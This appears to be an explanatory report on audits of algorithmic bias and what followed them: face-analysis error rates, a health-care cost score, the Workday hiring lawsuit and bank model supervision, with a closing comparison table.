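IBM had started work on a new model before it heard about the results. Ruchir Puri, chief architect of the company's Watson system, said in MIT News' *Study finds gender and skin-type bias in commercial artificial-intelligence systems* that the model had taken eight or nine months and "isn't specifically a response to her paper." Work would then have begun in mid-2017, about half a year before IBM received the paper. Puri added that the company had taken it upon itself to address Buolamwini's questions, including her test. The audit may therefore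 have influenced how IBM finished and checked the model more than its decision to build it.

IBM also tested its new version on a similar set of faces and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker women, compared with the 17.0% that the outside researchers Raji and Buolamwini found. IBM counted only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident, while Raji and Buolamwini counted every answer.

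One weakness of the repeated test is that a company could have tuned its product to the faces in it. The researchers had not given the photographs to any company, but they had published enough detail for a company to rebuild the set.

### Gaps in what the audit didn't test

A later study, *Saving Face* (Raji, Gebru and colleagues, 2020), used different faces and more tasks. In October 2019, it tested software from Microsoft, Amazon and Clarifai on photographs of 80 celebrities. When the software guessed gender, the gap in accuracy between the best and worst groups was 0.25 percentage points for Microsoft, 0.5 for Amazon and 19.1 for Clarifai, which no earlier audit had covered.

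Amazon's result also suggests that naming a company matters, because its gap had been 31 points in August 2018, five months before *Actionable Auditing* named it. Some of the change may be because celebrity photographs are easier to classify than portraits of members of parliament, though they were evidently not easy for Clarifai.

The results for age were much worse. Even though the researchers counted a guess as correct if it was within eight years of the person's real age, Microsoft and Amazon both had gaps of about 29 points between groups. Raji and colleagues suggest that companies may fix only the task on which somebody has publicly tested them. That is plausible, but nobody had measured the age gaps before, so they could have been even larger in 2017. Clarifai had a smaller age gap of 11 points but was right about only 55% of faces, so an employer or police force that looked only at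 the gap could choose a poor product.

Police mostly use face software for another task, matching a suspect's photograph against others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 algorithms and found that false matches were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

### What the companies did later

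In June 2020, during protests in the United States over police violence against black people, IBM left the face recognition market. Amazon paused police use of its software, and Microsoft promised not to sell the technology to police until Congress passed a law on it. The audits had given campaigners evidence to cite, but the companies' decisions can't be credited to the audits alone because they came during the protests.

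Two years later, Microsoft withdrew the feature that Buolamwini and Gebru had tested. Its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition* announced that new customers could no longer use its general face service to infer gender, age or emotion, and that existing customers had until June 2023 to stop. The company kept these functions for some accessibility products, such as an app for blind people. One reason it gave was the risk of stereotyping and unfair denial of services, a risk that a lower error rate would not remove. Raji and colleagues had made a similar objection, that gender classification excludes transgender and non-binary people even when its output matches the label in the data.

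Repeating the original test would now be difficult. According to *Celebrating 5 Years of Gender Shades*, the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded, no longer distributes the photographs because European privacy law protects many of them. The League offers the companies' original 2017 results instead.

### A health-care score that predicted cost

In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied software that American hospitals and insurers used to find patients for programmes of closer care, with extra nurses and easier appointments. The software's score affected who received this extra help, whereas face analysis software rarely decides by itself what happens to a person.

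The programmes are for people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient would cost. Cost is easy to find in insurance records, and sick people usually cost more. But black patients at the hospital studied cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. So the software gave them lower scores, although it did not use race as an input.

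The researchers compared the scores of about 6,000 black and 43,500 white patients with their medical records. The hospital automatically selected patients with scores above the 97th percentile for the programme. At that percentile, black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients. If the hospital had chosen equally sick patients of both races, black patients would have made up 46.5% of those selected automatically, up from 17.7%.

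The software predicted cost about equally well for black and white patients, so an ordinary accuracy check could have missed the bias, and a fairness toolkit that treated cost as the true outcome would have found little wrong. The researchers found the bias because they had blood tests and diagnoses, which let them measure medical need separately.

The researchers also contacted the maker, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients across the country. At the same scores, black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The maker and the researchers then tried a score that combined predicted health with predicted cost, and the excess fell 84%, to 7,758. They changed only what the model predicted, without setting different thresholds by race or adding race to the model.

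That result comes from a test on past records, and the effect in hospitals is much less clear. The paper did not name the product, but the press soon identified it as one sold by Optum, part of UnitedHealth Group. In October 2019, two New York State regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, demanding that it show the software was not discriminatory or stop using it. Optum defended the cost prediction as accurate and said hospitals could consider other information about a patient. There seems to be no public follow-up that compares enrolment before and after a change, as Raji and Buolamwini did for error rates, so it is still unknown whether black patients at hospitals that used the product now get more help. The study did change research practice. Obermeyer and others published a guide in 2021 to help organisations look for the same mistake in other tools.

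### Suing the vendor

In employment, the most important attempt to hold a developer liable for bias is the lawsuit Derek Mobley filed in 2023 against Workday, whose software thousands of employers use to receive and sort applications. WSB-TV's *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings* (2026) reports his claim that the company's algorithm discriminated against him because he is black, over 40 and disabled. He had applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's system without success, and one rejection arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied.

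Title VII defines an employer to include its agents. Mobley's lawyers argue that an employer that lets software screen out applicants has delegated part of hiring to its supplier, in this case Workday, even though Workday did not employ anyone in these cases or reject anyone in its own name. If they are right, the vendor can be liable alongside the employer, which would give the vendor in the hiring example a reason to change its model.

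Judge Rita Lin dismissed the first version of the complaint in January 2024, but that July she let Mobley proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She reasoned that Workday's tools, as Mobley described them, took part in deciding whom to reject rather than merely applying each employer's criteria. Under her reasoning, a company that sells spreadsheet software would not become an agent just because an employer used it to sort applicants. She rejected the claims that Workday was an employment agency and that it had discriminated on purpose.

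In May 2025 she provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 or over to pursue the age discrimination claim together. The standard at that stage is lenient, and the ruling mainly meant that people could be told about the case and choose to join. In June 2026 she refused to dismiss claims under California law because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

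More than 15,000 people have joined the lawsuit. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the group suing over age discrimination and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge." It says each customer chooses whether to switch on the three disputed features and how to configure them, so a court would have to examine each job at each employer. It also argues that there is no evidence its AI scored or screened most of the people who joined.

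People join a case like the one against Workday because they didn't get the job, so their statements would describe rejection at employers with and without the disputed features even if the features made rejection more likely for older applicants. This weakens Workday's argument that plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A useful comparison would need the selection rates of all applicants by age. Bot Mutiny reports that the data disclosed in the case doesn't include ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age.

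The judge is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. So far she has decided only that the claims can go forward. No court has found that Workday's tools discriminate or ordered the company to change them, and no public evidence shows that it has changed its models because of the case. Other vendors may already be testing more carefully because they could be held liable, but they have little reason to publish the results while the law is unsettled. The EEOC supported the agent theory in a 2024 brief, but the case doesn't depend on the agency's continued support.

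### Independent checks inside banks

Regulators pressed banks to check their models long before most employers had heard of algorithmic bias. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance on model risk, the danger of losses or bad decisions from a faulty or misused model. The guidance asked banks to keep a list of their models and have each one validated by people who neither built it nor relied on it for their work. These people check the model's theory and data, monitor it in use and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. They also need enough authority to get the model changed, which the regulators called "effective challenge".

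The guidance was not a law, but examiners visited regularly and could criticise a bank that fell short. Large banks responded by building permanent validation departments. This fits practitioners' reports, reviewed by Deng and colleagues, that regulation helps them get resources. But validators mainly protect the bank. A credit model that predicts defaults accurately can pass validation while approving far fewer black applicants than white ones.

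Fair-lending examinations dealt with that second problem. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination in lending, and regulators long interpreted it to cover disparate impact. Except for mortgages, lenders generally may not ask applicants their race, so examiners estimated it from surnames and addresses. If a model produced a large gap between groups, examiners could ask whether another model would serve the lender about as well with less disparity. Developers search for such a model by training many versions with different variables and settings, then comparing their accuracy and approval rates.

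In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) reported that its examiners had themselves searched for alternatives to the models of some credit card lenders. They found some that appeared to reduce disparities while predicting about as well, and directed the lenders to look for such models in future. The CFPB did not name the lenders or disclose whether any had replaced its model, so outsiders cannot confirm whether the supervision worked.

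In 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that the online lender Upstart quoted higher prices to a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically black university, than to an otherwise identical graduate of New York University. Upstart changed how its model used information about applicants' education and agreed to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its lending repeatedly. Relman Colfax later identified an alternative model with a smaller gap in approvals for black applicants. The alternative was less accurate, and the review ended in 2024 without agreement on whether that loss was acceptable.

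### What is left of bank supervision

Federal regulators have since withdrawn much of this pressure. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give disparate-impact enforcement the lowest priority, and in July 2025 the OCC told its examiners to stop looking for disparate impact. In April 2026 the CFPB adopted a rule, to take effect in July 2026, under which the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not cover disparate impact. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, but federal examiners no longer have the same basis for asking a lender to find a less discriminatory model.

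In April 2026, the banking agencies replaced their 2011 model-risk guidance with a version that leaves more to each bank's judgment and is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It does not cover generative AI. A large bank still has good financial reasons to validate a credit model, since bad predictions cost it money, but it has no such reason to look for a model that is fairer and equally profitable.

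State enforcement can make a lender change its practice. In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general reached a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, over claims that it had failed to test its underwriting model for disparate impact. The settlement also required Earnest to set up regular testing and oversight of its models.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the four main cases on the conditions that might explain why some produced visible change and others did not.

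| Case | Was the target named? | Could outsiders measure the result? | Who could impose a cost? | Did anyone repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face analysis | Yes | Yes | Customers and the press | Yes, on the same faces and later on others |
| Health-care score | By the press, not the study | Only with a hospital's records | Customers and state regulators | The maker did, on its own records |
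| Workday | Yes | Not so far | A court | No |
| Banks | Rarely | No, but examiners could | Regulators, less so since 2025 | Yes, at examinations |

Face analysis products improved most visibly, though no regulator threatened to fine their makers. These companies sold similar software to the same customers, and a published ranking made the worst of them easy to identify. New York City's law could have had a similar effect on hiring tools, but it was weakly enforced, so employers could stay out of any ranking by publishing nothing.

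These examples may overstate how well publicity works compared with law, because people write about audits that led to a change and tend to forget those that companies ignored. Face analysis was also unusually easy to test, since anyone could open an account, submit photographs and compare the results with the truth. Hiring tools are harder to test. A researcher could submit invented CVs that differ only in a name or a graduation date, but would have no correct answers to compare the results with, and only the employer and vendor have records of what happened to real applicants. In a lawsuit, a court can order them to hand over those records, but the records won't show applicants' ages if nobody recorded them.
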